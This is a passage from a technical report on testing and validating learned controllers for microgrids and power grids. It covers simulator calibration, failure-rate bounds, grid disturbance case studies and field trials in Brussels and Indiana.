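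In the example, a layer with an exact model allows the stop at 12.4%, because it needs 49.5 kWh in the cells above the 5% limit. If engineers allow for a possible fade to 85% of the battery's original capacity and a gauge that may read five points too high, the 49.5 kWh becomes 8.7% of capacity and the required reading rises to 8.7 + 5 + 5, or roughly 19%. If they also allow for a cut-off at 18% instead of 5%, the required reading rises to about 32%.

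The village could then run without generators only between 32% and 90% charge, instead of between 12% and 90%. It would lose a quarter of that range even if its battery were in perfect health. It would also lose some of the 24% fuel saving, though the study does not show how much. The engineers would also have to suspect the early cut-off to allow for it. With the bound of 19%, a cold night could still black out the village.

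A failed start is harder to bound. In the worst case, the generator never starts again, so the only safe policy is never to stop the last one running. The industry rules already require this. Keeping one generator at its minimum burns 40 litres an hour, even when the village could run on wind and battery power alone. A learned controller this cautious would therefore give up one of its main ways of saving fuel.

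Könighofer and colleagues suggest a probabilistic safety layer for parts that rarely fail. The layer allows an action if the chance of disaster within a set period stays below a threshold. They argue that assuming these parts never fail is too optimistic, and that assuming they always fail is too pessimistic to be useful. In their drone simulations, layers that tolerated a 3% or 5% risk led to faster learning and higher rewards than either no layer or a layer that tolerated no risk.

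However, the threshold applies to each decision, and small risks add up. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, such a layer may allow an action with a 10% chance of disaster at every step because the controller could still behave safely afterwards. A policy that takes this action four times has a 34% chance of disaster. If a village's policy stops the last generator ten times a day and each stop has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a blackout, the chance of at least one blackout in a year is 31%. To keep the yearly chance at 1%, the risk per stop would have to be about one in 360,000. At ten stops a day, an operator would wait about a century on average to see one such blackout, so the village's records could not confirm that the threshold was met.

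## What tests in simulation can show

A village's own records are too short to reveal a blackout that happens once in several decades, so engineers look for such failures in simulation. At the speed of Nekoei and colleagues' system, an ordinary processor simulates a year in about seven hours, so 30 processors can simulate 30 years overnight. The results are evidence about the village only if the simulator behaves like the village.

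Grid engineers check models by verification and validation, and FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) approved a definition of each. Model verification means reviewing design and settings documents to confirm that the model represents the equipment. Model validation means comparing simulation results with measurements. A model can pass one check and fail the other. A battery model with every value copied correctly from the data sheet does not reflect the capacity the battery has lost over years of use, and a model tuned to last month's measurements may contain two wrong values whose effects cancel.

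### The 1996 blackout that the standard models missed

On 10 August 1996 the grid of western North America broke into four islands, and 7.49 million customers lost power. Engineers at the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the transmission network in the Pacific Northwest, then tried to reproduce the event in simulation. *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999) describes the results.

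First, a 500 kV line carrying 1,300 MW sagged close to a tree and short-circuited. Its power shifted to other lines, and voltages fell. Five minutes later, two more lines failed, and 13 generators at the McNary hydroelectric plant began to trip one after another. The power flowing to California started to swing up and down about every four seconds. The swings grew until the lines between Oregon and California disconnected, 75 seconds after the first generator tripped.

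The engineers first simulated these events with the standard database, which combined data from the region's utilities. In the simulation, the swings died out, voltages held, and frequency dipped only 60% as far as it had on the real grid. A planner who had tested these failures the day before would have concluded that the grid could survive them.

It took five changes to make the simulation match:

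- a detailed model of the direct-current line to California and its controls
- secondary control at three large dams, which such studies usually left out
- no quick response from large steam turbines, because many of them take minutes to raise their output
- the voltage controls and limits of power stations on the lower Columbia River
- loads that included electric motors

Several of these were mechanisms missing from the model, so adjusting its existing numbers could not have made up for them. Secondary control even made things worse by raising output at dams whose power had to cross the lines already under stress.

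The repaired model reproduced the swings well. Negative damping in the table means the swings grow. At −7.62%, each swing is about 62% larger than the one before.

| Stage | Recorded | Simulated after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Swings begin | 0.266 Hz, damping 0% | 0.247 Hz, damping 0% |
| After secondary control acts | 0.242 Hz, damping −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, damping −2.62% |
| Just before the break-up | 0.217 Hz, damping −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, damping −6.35% |

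The engineers had used this same event to repair the model, so the match is weaker evidence about the next event. They made the load change last, because the simulation still damped the swings too strongly after the other four changes. Years later, Kosterev (2013) wrote in *System Model Validation* that engineers can tune load models to reproduce past events accurately, but that the models predict future behaviour only in principle and not in detail.

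In response to the blackout, the regional reliability council began to require performance tests of power plants, with mandatory updates every five years, and used the results in model validation, according to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015).

### Calibrating the simulator

A microgrid operator can apply the same discipline before trusting a learned controller. The islanded community described earlier is a good test case. Because of five modest errors, the model predicted that the community's battery would last 28.5 minutes when it actually lasted 13.3, less than the 15 minutes its generator needed to start.

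Calibration chooses the simulator's parameters $\theta$ so that its output $\hat y_t$ comes as close as possible to the measurements $y_t$:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\ \sum_t\big(y_t-\hat y_t(\theta)\big)^2$$

Fitting a simulator to measurements can correct a parameter only if the measurements depend on it. Suppose the records cover a mild year in which the battery's charge never fell below 20%. Every cut-off below 20% then matches the records equally well, so the fit can't distinguish the assumed 10% from the true 12%.

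Errors in two parameters can also cancel. Delivering 100 kWh lowers the charge by $100/(\eta C)$, so a 425 kWh battery with 92% efficiency and a 400 kWh battery with 98% efficiency fit discharge data almost equally well. Charging data distinguish them, because taking in 100 kWh raises the charge by $100\,\eta/C$.

Fitting the simulator to the charge gauge causes a subtler problem. The gauge is still calibrated to the battery's original capacity of 500 kWh, so the fitted simulator will also put the capacity at about 500 kWh, although it is now 425. Engineers can get around the gauge by charging the battery fully and then discharging it until it cuts off, with a generator running as backup. The model predicts that 428 kWh will reach customers, but only 344 do. This test shows the combined effect of the errors in capacity, cut-off and efficiency, but not how much each contributes. On a mild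 day, it would also miss a cut-off that comes early only in the cold.

### Testing on periods the simulator has not seen

A calibrated simulator should then predict weeks that were not used to calibrate it. *Use of PMUs for System Model Validation* (Allen and Kosterev, 2013) describes how to test this for a large grid. Engineers pick a recorded disturbance, set the model to the conditions just before it, and simulate what follows. For a microgrid, engineers can replay the recorded load, weather and battery commands and compare the simulated battery charge with the measured one.

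Small errors are easier to detect in a longer replay because they build up, unless the simulator restarts from the measured charge every hour. At 50 kW, an efficiency of 92% instead of 95% changes the gauge by only a third of a percentage point in an hour, which is easy to mistake for noise. After six hours without a restart, the gap is about two points.

The same held-out weeks can also test the policy. Neighbouring hours have similar weather, so engineers should hold back whole weeks or seasons instead of scattered hours. This test detects a simulator or policy that has fitted the quirks of its training data, but it can't detect problems that are absent from both the training and test periods. For example, calibrating a simulator on data from May and testing it on data from June doesn't show whether it is accurate in January.

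### Random scenarios and the 3/T limit

Next, engineers run the policy through many simulated years, with weather, load, forecast errors and equipment faults drawn at random from stated distributions. These runs can reveal failures that are fairly common under those distributions. In 30 simulated years, a type of blackout that happens once in five years should appear about six times, while one that happens once in 300 years has only about a 10% chance of appearing at all.

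Often the policy survives every run. If failures are independent and occur at an average rate of $\lambda$ per year, the probability of seeing none in $T$ years is

$$P(\text{no failures})=e^{-\lambda T}$$

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a failure-free run would still have a 5% chance:

$$e^{-\lambda T}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{T}\approx\frac{3}{T}$$

If a controller runs for $T$ years without failing, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about $3/T$ per year. Engineers therefore need 30 failure-free years to show, at that confidence level, that it fails less than once in ten years. If it fails once during the test, the bound rises to about $4.7/T$ and they need about 47 years.

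A controller that is safer than required may also not pass the test. If it fails on average once in 30 years, a third of the allowed rate, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 30 years without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it must fail only about once in 285 years.

Nekoei and colleagues reported 100 test days without violations, or 0.27 years. Even if those days were independent, the bound would rule out only rates above about 11 violations a year.

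#### Why one recorded year is not enough

Reshuffling the days of a single recorded year can produce thousands of simulated years, but it adds no information about how one year differs from another. Suppose a cold spell that arrives about once in ten years causes a blackout. There is roughly a 90% chance that the recorded year doesn't contain one. In that case, 1,000 reshuffled years won't contain one either, and the formula with $T = 1{,}000$ gives a bound of one failure in 333 years, although the true rate is one in ten. For failures that depend on the kind of year, $T$ should still be one, however many reshuffled years are simulated.

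Shuffling can also destroy patterns that the record contains. Suppose 10% of days are calm, and a calm day follows a calm day 70% of the time. The chance that five given days in a row are all calm is $0.1\times0.7^4$, or 2.4%. If the simulator shuffles the days independently, the chance drops to 0.001%, so the simulation rarely includes the long calm spells that empty a battery. Resampling whole weeks preserves more of these spells, and random noise adds variety, but neither produces a winter unlike the one on record. Weather archives can help because they often go back decades, but load records rarely do, and old ones reflect the equipment people owned at the time.

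#### Why the bound holds for the simulator and not the plant

Even 1,000 truly independent simulated years bound only the failures that the simulator can produce. Let $q$ be the probability that the simulator leaves out something important, and $\lambda_w$ the failure rate if it does. The expected rate in the real microgrid is then at most about

$$(1-q)\,\frac{3}{T}+q\,\lambda_w$$

Suppose engineers think there is a 5% chance that they have missed a battery fault that would cause a blackout every two years. With $T=1{,}000$, the formula gives $0.003+0.025$, or about one blackout in 36 years, and almost all of that comes from doubt about the model. A million simulated years would improve the figure only to one blackout in 40 years. At that point, a cold-weather test of the battery is more useful than any amount of further simulation. The value of $q$ is a judgement, and engineers may well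 disagree about it.

### Searching for failures on purpose

Random sampling spends most of its time on ordinary days. A search instead looks for the scenario $\omega$, within a permitted set $\Omega$, that leaves the policy with the smallest safety margin $m$:

$$\min_{\omega\in\Omega}\ m(\omega)$$

In the community's example, the margin is the battery's life minus the 15 minutes that the generator needs. A simple search tries each of the five errors, keeps the most damaging one and repeats with those that remain. The wrong charge reading cuts the battery's life from 28.5 to 21.4 minutes. Adding the faded capacity cuts it to 18.2 minutes, the early cut-off to 15.7 and the higher load to 13.7, which causes a blackout. The search takes 14 trial runs. Random sampling, with each error present on 8% of evenings as before, would take about 67 simulated years to produce the same combination once.

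A search doesn't show how often its failures happen, because it picks scenarios instead of drawing them at random. Importance sampling can estimate that frequency. Engineers draw each error with a probability of 50% instead of 8%, so the four decisive errors coincide in one run out of 16. They give each such run a weight of $(0.08/0.5)^4$, about 0.00066, which yields the correct frequency of one evening in 24,400. The result still depends on the 8% figure and on the assumption that the errors are independent, which may not hold in cold weather.

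A search that finds no failures is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the permitted set of test cases may be too narrow or the search may have got stuck.

### Sweeping the battery and load parameters

A sensitivity sweep moves one parameter at a time, well beyond its expected range, until the policy fails. For the community's plan of starting the generator at a reading of 30%, the failure points are:

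| Quantity | Value in the model | Plan fails if everything else is right | Plan fails if capacity is 425 kWh and the true charge is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | 200 kW | above 380 kW | above 242 kW |
| Cut-off | 10% | above 19.5% | above 12.6% |
| Efficiency | 0.95 | below 0.50 | below 0.78 |

The plan looks robust in the third column, but the fourth shows that two other errors leave it little margin. Engineers should therefore repeat a sweep with the other parameters at unfavourable values. The table also shows that the cut-off and the evening load need careful testing before deployment, while the efficiency hardly matters for this plan.

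Unlike the other steps, a sweep doesn't require anyone to think of a cause first. An engineer who has never heard of weak cells can still move the cut-off to 20%, see the plan fail and ask whether a real battery could cut off there. But a sweep can vary only the quantities in the simulator, so it would have missed the dip counters in Virginia's data centres.

### Plants that did not match their submitted models

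After 1996 the industry had rules for validating power plants, but inverter-connected plants brought the problem back. Inverters are the electronics that link solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines to the grid, and their software settings determine how they respond to a disturbance. By 2025, NERC had analysed ten large events since 2016 in which such plants unexpectedly cut a total of about 15,000 MW of output. NERC's *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025) states that planning studies had not predicted these events and that NERC could not reproduce them afterwards in its own studies.

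NERC's *Odessa Disturbance* (2021), on an event in Texas, called for better validation of system models. Another disturbance at Odessa followed in 2022, involving about 1,700 MW of plants. *Why Aren’t We Predicting Large-Scale Disturbances?*, published by ESIG, an association of grid engineers, reports that none of the models, whether simplified or detailed electromagnetic ones, reproduced how its plant had behaved. Finer physics alone therefore did not solve the problem.

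Battery plants have the same weakness. NERC's *2022 California Battery Energy Storage System Disturbances* (2023) covers the first major events involving them. In March and April 2022, short circuits caused some of the inverters at each affected battery plant to trip, even though the protection cleared the short circuits normally, within about 75 milliseconds. The most common cause of the trips was protection against unbalanced current, which earlier reports on solar plants had not listed as a cause.

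One reason for the mismatches is that the settings in the models can differ from those in the equipment. NERC (2025) asked owners for their equipment settings and compared them with the models, using data from 150 plants. The table shows how often the values agreed.

| Setting | Field value matches the owner's model file | Field value matches the region-wide planning model |
|---|---|---|
| Response to frequency, on or off | 87% | 87% |
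| Strength of response to low frequency | 41% | 46% |
| Strength of response to high frequency | 40% | 30% |
| Voltage at which low-voltage mode starts | 38% | 27% |
| Voltage at which high-voltage mode starts | 52% | 37% |

Some of the disagreement may be clerical, because many owners needed manufacturers or consultants to fill in the form. That is still worrying, because it means the owners did not have their own plants' settings to hand.

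A model can also be accurate when it is checked but wrong a month later. WECC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* (2025), a joint report with NERC and California's grid operator, describes four events in 2024 that each cut output by 532 to 1,046 MW. In one, owners had already changed their settings to prevent trips, but a firmware update had restored the old ones. ERCOT's *IBRWG Update* (2026), from a working group at the Texas grid operator, still attributes such events to settings and firmware resets rather than equipment limits.

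Tighter standards that FERC approved in February 2026 require planners to compare their system models with actual behaviour at least every 24 months. They exempt older plants from supplying a detailed electromagnetic model if the manufacturer no longer supports one. Several grid operators objected that planners could not assess reliability accurately without those models. NERC replied that building the models would require owners to deliberately stress their plants, which could endanger the grid, and FERC sided with NERC. A village that wants to learn where its battery really cuts off faces the same trade-off on a smaller scale.

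### Stating where a simulator is valid

Calling a simulation model "validated" means little without stating the range of behaviour it covers. *Model Validation based on Events* (Cheng, 2024) gives ranges for the tools Texas planners use. The simplified models for large-system studies run in steps of 1–4 milliseconds and cover behaviour up to 10 Hz, while the electromagnetic models run in steps of 5–50 microseconds and capture fast inverter controls. The simplified models are therefore the wrong tool for studying a 30 Hz oscillation.

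A range for the community's simulator might be charge between 20% and 90%, battery power up to 250 kW, load between 100 and 300 kW, temperature above −5 °C, and predictions up to six hours ahead. In that range, the simulated charge is within three percentage points of the measured charge on 95% of evenings.

The three points can come from the held-out data. Suppose engineers have 100 held-out evenings and rank the errors by size. If the next evening resembles these, its error is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking, so it has a 5/101 chance, or about 5%, of exceeding the 96th-smallest error. This guarantee doesn't hold for a different kind of evening, so the list of conditions has to come with it.

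The record also has to cover conditions in combination. If it includes evenings at −5 °C and evenings with a load of 300 kW but none with both, the simulator has not been validated for a cold evening with high load. Da and colleagues provide a useful checklist of four sources of the gap between simulation and reality: what the policy observes, how the equipment carries out its commands, how the system responds, and how the reward scores the result. A statement about the charge alone leaves out delayed commands and gauge readings that differ from the true charge.

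### Detecting departure in operation

Once the controller is running, software can check whether each condition is within the stated range. It can detect when new heat pumps push the load above 300 kW, or when a night is colder than any in the data.

Large grids can also move outside the range of conditions previously observed. In a disturbance in Wyoming on 13 November 2025, the frequency of the western grid changed 16% to 74% faster than the previous record, according to WECC's *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance Presentation* (2026). The grid withstood the disturbance, with a frequency response more than twice the required size. WECC then asked larger plants for their measurements from one minute before the event to five minutes after it. Engineers can use such data to test whether models they had checked against slower events are still accurate.

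Equipment can also change while every condition stays within range. Allen and Kosterev warn that small discrepancies, each of which looks insignificant, add up as a model drifts away from the real system. Monitoring software can catch this by tracking the error $r_t$, the predicted charge minus the measured one, and keeping a running sum:

$$S_t=\max\Big(0,\ S_{t-1}+\frac{r_t}{\sigma}-0.5\Big)$$

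where $\sigma$ is the normal spread of the error. Suppose $\sigma$ is one percentage point, and the battery's efficiency slips from 95% to 92%. On an evening when the battery delivers 150 kWh, the gauge then falls about one point further than predicted. The sum grows by 0.5 an evening on average and reaches an alarm level of 5 after about ten evenings. An alarm that waits for a single error of three points would take about 44 evenings. Both would raise a false alarm roughly once in two or three years.

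The running sum misses faded capacity, which doesn't show up in the gauge's readings, and an early cut-off, which doesn't show up until the night it happens. Repeating the full discharge test every few months, including once in the cold, checks for both. The settings should be compared again after any firmware update.

Monitoring also depends on the quality of the recordings. None of the battery plants in the 2022 California events met the grid operator's requirement to record data every 10 milliseconds, and NERC found that several plants' meters froze on their last value when the fault began. A monitor reading a frozen meter would show no change if the battery tripped.

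The AINETUS component designed to predict a learned controller's failures does not check whether the simulator still matches the grid, which an operator would also want to know. *Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems*, Xie's review of work mostly from 2020 to 2025, finds that research on runtime monitoring and fallback remains fragmented and seldom connects to control-room procedures. An alarm is useful only if there is a procedure for responding to it. In the village, that procedure could be to return control to the existing rules until someone has tested the battery.

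## Tests on real equipment

Tests on a real battery can reveal kinds of failure that a simulator lacks, including those that nobody thought to simulate. They run in real time, however, so a test that covers a year takes a year. Most tests of learned controllers on real equipment have therefore lasted weeks or less and give little information about how often those failures happen.

Many tests on real equipment are hardware-in-the-loop tests, which connect the equipment to simulated or emulated parts. If the customers are emulated, for example, a controller can make mistakes without cutting off anyone's power.

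### Four controllers in four houses

In *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning*, Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024) compared four controllers on copies of four houses' electrical circuits in Brussels. Each copy had a real battery, real solar panels and an official electricity meter. Electric heaters simulated the residents' electricity use, drawing power in all four copies according to the same recordings from a real household and a real electric-car driver.

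The houses stayed connected to the grid, so an empty battery did not cause a blackout. The main safety limit protected the house's circuit breaker, and the researchers set it at 9.2 kW in either direction. Every 15 minutes, a controller chose the power of the battery and the car charger:

- The rules charged the battery from surplus solar power, discharged it to cover the house's demand, and charged the car at full power as soon as it arrived.
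- MPC planned ahead with forecasts of demand, solar output and car use.
- The decision trees were short chains of yes-or-no questions about quantities such as the price and the battery's charge. A search algorithm tried a million candidates in a simulator and kept the best.
- The learned policies, one per house, first imitated the rules using three months of data and then continued to learn on the real equipment.

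A safety layer checked the commands of all four controllers every five seconds and projected unsafe ones onto permitted values. The electricity bill combined hourly market prices, fees of €0.114 per kilowatt-hour taken from the grid, and a monthly charge of €3.50 per kilowatt for the highest quarter-hour of imports.

The batteries ranged from 3.55 to 15.3 kWh, so a controller that stayed in the house with the largest one would have had an advantage. The researchers therefore moved the controllers to different houses every day at 15:00. They used each of the 24 possible assignments of four controllers to four houses twice, so each controller spent 12 of the 48 test days in each house. Each day, all four controllers faced the same weather, prices and demand.

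Every battery also had to be full at the handover, so no controller could save money by leaving an empty battery for the next one. To check whether the schedule favored any controller, the researchers simulated MPC with perfect forecasts on each controller's own sequence of days and houses. The four costs ranged from €137.9 to €139.5, so differences in the schedule changed the cost by only about 1%.

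The daily handover forced batteries to charge in the early afternoon, sometimes while the car was charging too. It also let the charge gauges recalibrate every day, which may not happen for weeks in ordinary use. Even so, one battery's reading repeatedly jumped from 85% to 95% during recalibration.

### Costs and overloads

The table shows totals for each controller over the 48 days.

| Controller | Real cost | Simulated cost | Energy from the grid | Energy above the grid limit |
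|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | €171.7 | €166.6 | 595 kWh | 408.4 Wh |
| Decision trees | €171.7 | €169.9 | 639 kWh | 27.1 Wh |
| MPC | €172.8 | €157.8 | 695 kWh | 295.5 Wh |
| Learned policies | €216.1 | €208.6 | 992 kWh | 593.9 Wh |

The rules, decision trees and MPC came within 0.6% of each other in cost. Chance variation in the schedule had a larger effect than that, so the experiment cannot show how they rank. All three cost about 24% more than simulated MPC with perfect forecasts, so a better controller could still lower the cost.

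The learned policies cost 25.5% more than the other three controllers. They were still training, and each had only 1,152 decisions to learn from over 12 days in its house. Three of the four policies, all except the one in house 2, moved closer to the perfect-forecast result during the test. In earlier simulations by some of the same researchers, a learned policy took about 19 weeks to reach 95% of MPC's performance and about two years to match it. The Brussels result is therefore evidence that learning on real equipment is slow, but it does not show how a fully trained policy would perform.

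Ruddick and colleagues estimate that two years of learning would add about €334 to each household's bills, which they suggest may be less than the cost of engineering an MPC. But the rules kept costs as low as MPC did without any training or modelling, so they are a better comparison for a household considering the learned policy.

The decision trees were trained on data from January to March but tested from April to June, and they had trouble with the change of season. In house 3, the tree charged the battery from midnight until 15:00, which may make sense in winter but wastes free solar power in May. In simulation, replacing that part of the tree with the ordinary rule would have cut the total cost by €10.5 and made the trees cheaper than the rules. The researchers found the problem by reading the tree, which they could not have done with a neural network.

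### Batteries that stopped early

All four controllers exceeded the grid limit, even though the safety layer meant to prevent this checked their commands. The amounts were small. The learned policies' excess of 593.9 Wh over the whole test is equivalent to exceeding the limit by 1 kW for 36 minutes.

The largest cause was the batteries' behaviour at low charge. The safety layer assumed that a battery could deliver its full power until it was empty, but two of the batteries stopped at 5%. One of those also lost 500 W of its power at 10%. A third could continue discharging below 10% only without interruption. If it paused at 8%, it could not discharge again until it had charged above 10%. The researchers found none of this in the manufacturers' documentation.

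Suppose the 3.2 kW battery in house 1 has stopped discharging at 5% charge, the car is charging at 7.4 kW, the rest of the house is using 2.5 kW and the sun has set. The safety layer calculates that the grid must supply 9.9 − 3.2 = 6.7 kW and approves the commands. The battery delivers nothing, so the house draws 9.9 kW from the grid, 0.7 kW over the limit. Five seconds later the layer reads a charge of 5%, repeats the calculation and approves the commands again.

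MPC made the same mistake when it planned the car's charging, because it used nearly the same battery model. Engineers might expect a planner and a separate safety layer to provide two chances to catch an error. But if both rely on one wrong model, they fail together. Let $q$ be the chance that the shared model is wrong in a way that misleads both, and let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be their chances of failing for separate reasons. Then

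$$P(\text{both fail})=q+(1-q)\,p_1p_2$$

If all three chances are 0.5%, each safeguard fails about 1% of the time. If the failures were independent, both safeguards would fail together about once in 10,000 cases. Instead, they fail together about once in 200, and removing every separate error from both would hardly change that. The village controller in the earlier simulation has this weakness too, because its policy trained on the same battery equations that its safety layer uses.

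A safeguard that relies on different information does not share this weakness. The main circuit breaker responds to the actual current and needs no battery model, but it protects the wiring by cutting off the house. A gentler check would compare the battery's measured output with its command and slow the car's charging if the battery delivered too little. If that took ten seconds, the overload in the example would total about 2 Wh. Ruddick and colleagues point to a related remedy that Ceusters and others had tested in simulation, a safety layer that updates its own equations.

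The decision trees came from a simulator that also let batteries discharge to zero, yet they exceeded the limit by only 27.1 Wh. They usually charged the car at lower power, so the house rarely came close to the limit. This margin protected against the simulator's battery error, though nobody had designed it to. The rules, by contrast, often emptied the battery early and always charged the car at full power.

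### Reactive power, warm heaters and late readings

Another omission blew the main circuit breaker of house 3. A breaker responds to current, which depends on apparent power $S$, a combination of active power $P$ and reactive power $Q$:

$$S=\sqrt{P^2+Q^2}$$

The safety layer limited only active power, which is sufficient only if reactive power is zero. The heaters and their dimmers drew more reactive power than the researchers expected. Measurements showed that the breaker's limit of 9.2 kVA corresponded to about 8.7 kW of active power, which implies roughly 3 kvar of reactive power. At the 9.2 kW that the layer allowed, the apparent power would have been about 9.7 kVA, or 5% over the limit.

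From 21 May the layer limited apparent power instead. The table understates the overloads because it still counts only active power above 9.2 kW, and so misses cases where a house exceeded the breaker's limit only because of reactive power.

The heaters caused a second error. They stood outdoors, and the power they drew for a given command changed with the weather and as they warmed up. The researchers used one calibration for all four houses, which left errors of about 150–200 W. The layer approved commands right up to the limit, so errors of that size were enough to cause violations.

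The layer's measurements also came from systems with different sampling rates and did not always refer to the same moment. If a cloud cuts solar output by 2 kW and the reading arrives late, the layer briefly counts 2 kW that is no longer being generated. One battery took 35–40 seconds to settle after a new command, several times the layer's five-second interval.

In ordinary conditions the layer's equations were accurate to about 10–20 W, so a check on a typical afternoon would have revealed no problem.

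The layer's solver also crashed in about 0.03% of its runs, or about 20 minutes per controller over the test. The researchers could not find the cause but suspected numerical instability.

### Nineteen discarded days

The experiment took 67 days to produce 48 valid ones. The researchers discarded 19 days for these reasons:

| Cause | Days lost |
|---|---|
| Breaker on the emulated loads of house 2 tripped | 6 |
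| A battery stopped responding | 5 |
| The control software stopped | 4 |
| Main breaker of house 3 blew | 2 |
| A grid meter failed | 2 |

The battery in house 4 accounted for three of those days. It stopped responding when fully charged, and the researchers' first fix, limiting its charge to 95%, did not work.

Leaving out the days with failures makes the cost comparison cleaner but removes the days that matter most for safety. A blown main breaker blacks out the household, but it does not appear in the cost results. Some of the failures came from the test rig and would not occur in a normal home, but unresponsive batteries and software crashes are ordinary faults that an operator has to plan for.

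### Where MPC lost its lead

In simulation, MPC cost €157.8, about 5% less than the rules. On the real equipment, it cost €172.8 and was no longer cheaper than the rules. Ruddick and colleagues compared the simulated and real results day by day and traced part of the €15 gap to three coding errors.

On one day, a car began charging at the moment of the handover, but the program did not pass this to MPC, which therefore did not use the battery to offset the car's demand. On another, a meter had failed the day before, and the program read the remaining data in the wrong order. MPC's forecast then included 300–400 W of solar power around midnight, so it charged the car too fast. The third error was that the real MPC, unlike the simulated one, did not move departures it expected after 15:00 forward to the handover.

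All three errors raised the highest quarter-hour of imports, and the monthly charge made each one expensive. Adding the errors to the simulation raised MPC's cost to €165, which closed about half of the gap.

Another €2.7 of MPC's gap comes from how the meters work. The simulator calculates one net figure for each quarter-hour, while a real meter records imports and exports separately. If MPC holds the battery at a fixed power while clouds pass, the house may import 0.2 kWh and export 0.2 kWh within the same 15 minutes. The simulator counts this as zero, but the household pays fees on the imports. The rules adjusted the battery continuously and lost only €0.5 this way. About €5 of MPC's gap remains, some of which may come from small differences between the real batteries and their data sheets.

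The rules used no forecasts, so forecasting bugs could not affect them. Comparisons in simulation miss this advantage of simple controllers because researchers seldom simulate their own programming mistakes. But the simulator also exposed the errors, which Ruddick and colleagues note would have been hard to spot without it.

Once the simulation included the coding errors, it predicted every controller's cost to within 4.5%, using the simple battery equation, a fixed efficiency and the manufacturers' figures. The same model had been too inaccurate for the safety layer, because a bill is summed over thousands of ordinary quarter-hours, while an overload depends on the few in which the battery is nearly empty.

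### A learned controller in an occupied house

The Brussels houses had no residents. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control for Residential HVAC* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) tested a learned controller and an MPC on the heating of an occupied 1920s house in Indiana. This was not a microgrid test, but it shows what happens when a controller learns while running in a home where people live. The researchers knew of only 43 days of earlier published field tests of reinforcement learning for home heating and cooling.

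The learned controller fitted a simple thermal model of the house, began by imitating the existing thermostat control, and then updated itself every night. It ran from 23 January to 23 February 2025. The model predictive controller (MPC) had run in February and March 2023. Each produced 23 valid days of data.

The researchers did not rotate the controllers daily, so they had to correct for the weather. For each controller, they fitted a curve of daily energy use against outdoor temperature and compared the curves between −7 and 5 °C. This does not account for sunshine or for changes in the residents' habits over two years, so the comparison is weaker than the one in Brussels.

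The learned controller used 22% less energy than the existing control, and MPC used 20% less. But the learned controller also kept the house cooler, and on a cold day it held the temperature setting at 19 °C although the residents had asked for 20 °C. After the researchers adjusted for indoor temperature, the learned controller's saving fell to 7.3%, with an uncertainty range from slightly below zero to about 15%, and MPC's fell to 12.7%. Comparing dispatchers by fuel use alone is misleading in the same way.

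Failures in the data connection or measurement system interrupted the learned controller five times, and about seven days were lost. They could also have corrupted what it learned. If the controller sets the thermostat to 20 °C but the message gets lost, the house stays at 18 °C and the log pairs a command to heat with no warming. At the next update, the controller learns that the heat pump is weaker than it is. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setting back from the thermostat before learning from the result. A microgrid policy would need a similar check, since a battery that fails to discharge would corrupt its data in the same way.

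The learned thermal model also drifted to physically impossible values, at one stage implying that sunshine cooled the house. The researchers blame several causes, including a lack of varied data and a mismatch between the sensor the model used and the one in the thermostat. They could see the error because the model's parameters had physical meanings, whereas the same mistake could go unnoticed in a neural network.

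The learned controller needed less engineering. The researchers estimate that setting it up in another house would take about two days, compared with five for MPC. At more than 1,000 dollars a day, either setup would cost a typical home several years of savings.

### Converters in the laboratory

Laboratory tests of faster control use real electronics but are much shorter. Researchers at KTH, a university in Stockholm, trained a group of policies to control the converters that connect solar panels, wind turbines and other sources to a local grid. Each converter holds the voltage steady without exchanging messages with the others in real time. *Deep Learning AI Targets Renewable Voltage Instability* (Cuthrell, 2024) reports that the method caused no voltage violations on a simulated network with 33 connection points. The team then demonstrated it on a laboratory microgrid, according to KTH's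 *AI protects power grid from fluctuations caused by renewable power and EVs* (2024).

Enlit World's *Open-source AI to protect power grids from DER fluctuations* describes the method as offering "guaranteed 100% safety". The method projects each action onto limits derived from the physics of the network, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the network data. In the earlier solar-farm example, a projection that assumed a line reactance of 3 ohms when the real one was 2 would predict a voltage rise of 700 volts when the actual rise was 800. It would therefore allow an action that breaks a 750-volt limit. Such figures are easy to get right in a laboratory microgrid, where researchers can measure every line.

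Nikravesh, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Q-learning based event triggered reactive power sharing in AC microgrids*, tested a learned secondary controller on three real converters. Converters in an islanded microgrid should share reactive power in proportion to their size, but differences between the lines upset the balance. The controller learns from measurements how to correct this. Its units exchange messages only when their learned estimates have changed by more than a set amount.

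When the researchers switched the controller on, the voltages returned to normal and the converters shared reactive power in the planned ratio. The voltages dipped briefly after an increase in load and then recovered. The system oscillated more and took longer to settle when messages were delayed by 200 milliseconds than when they were delayed by 100, but it remained stable.

This is good evidence that the algorithm can run fast enough on real equipment, but weaker evidence of how it would perform in a real microgrid. The runs lasted only seconds, and the researchers emulated the communication network inside the controller, so they did not test a real data link. A programmable power supply fed the converters and, unlike a battery, it does not run low. The claim that the method needs 68–74% fewer messages than its rivals comes from simulation. The paper also describes the laboratory units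 and loads as direct-current, which is hard to reconcile with a test of reactive power, a property of alternating current.

### Microgrid trials in 2025 and 2026

Recent microgrid project announcements mostly describe plans. *New York's Alfred University, Clean-Tech Startup Partner on AI-Powered Microgrid Controller* (Microgrid Knowledge, August 2026) reported that the university and its partner, Ranial Systems, expected to finish testing their controller in November. It is intended for large batteries and commercial microgrids.

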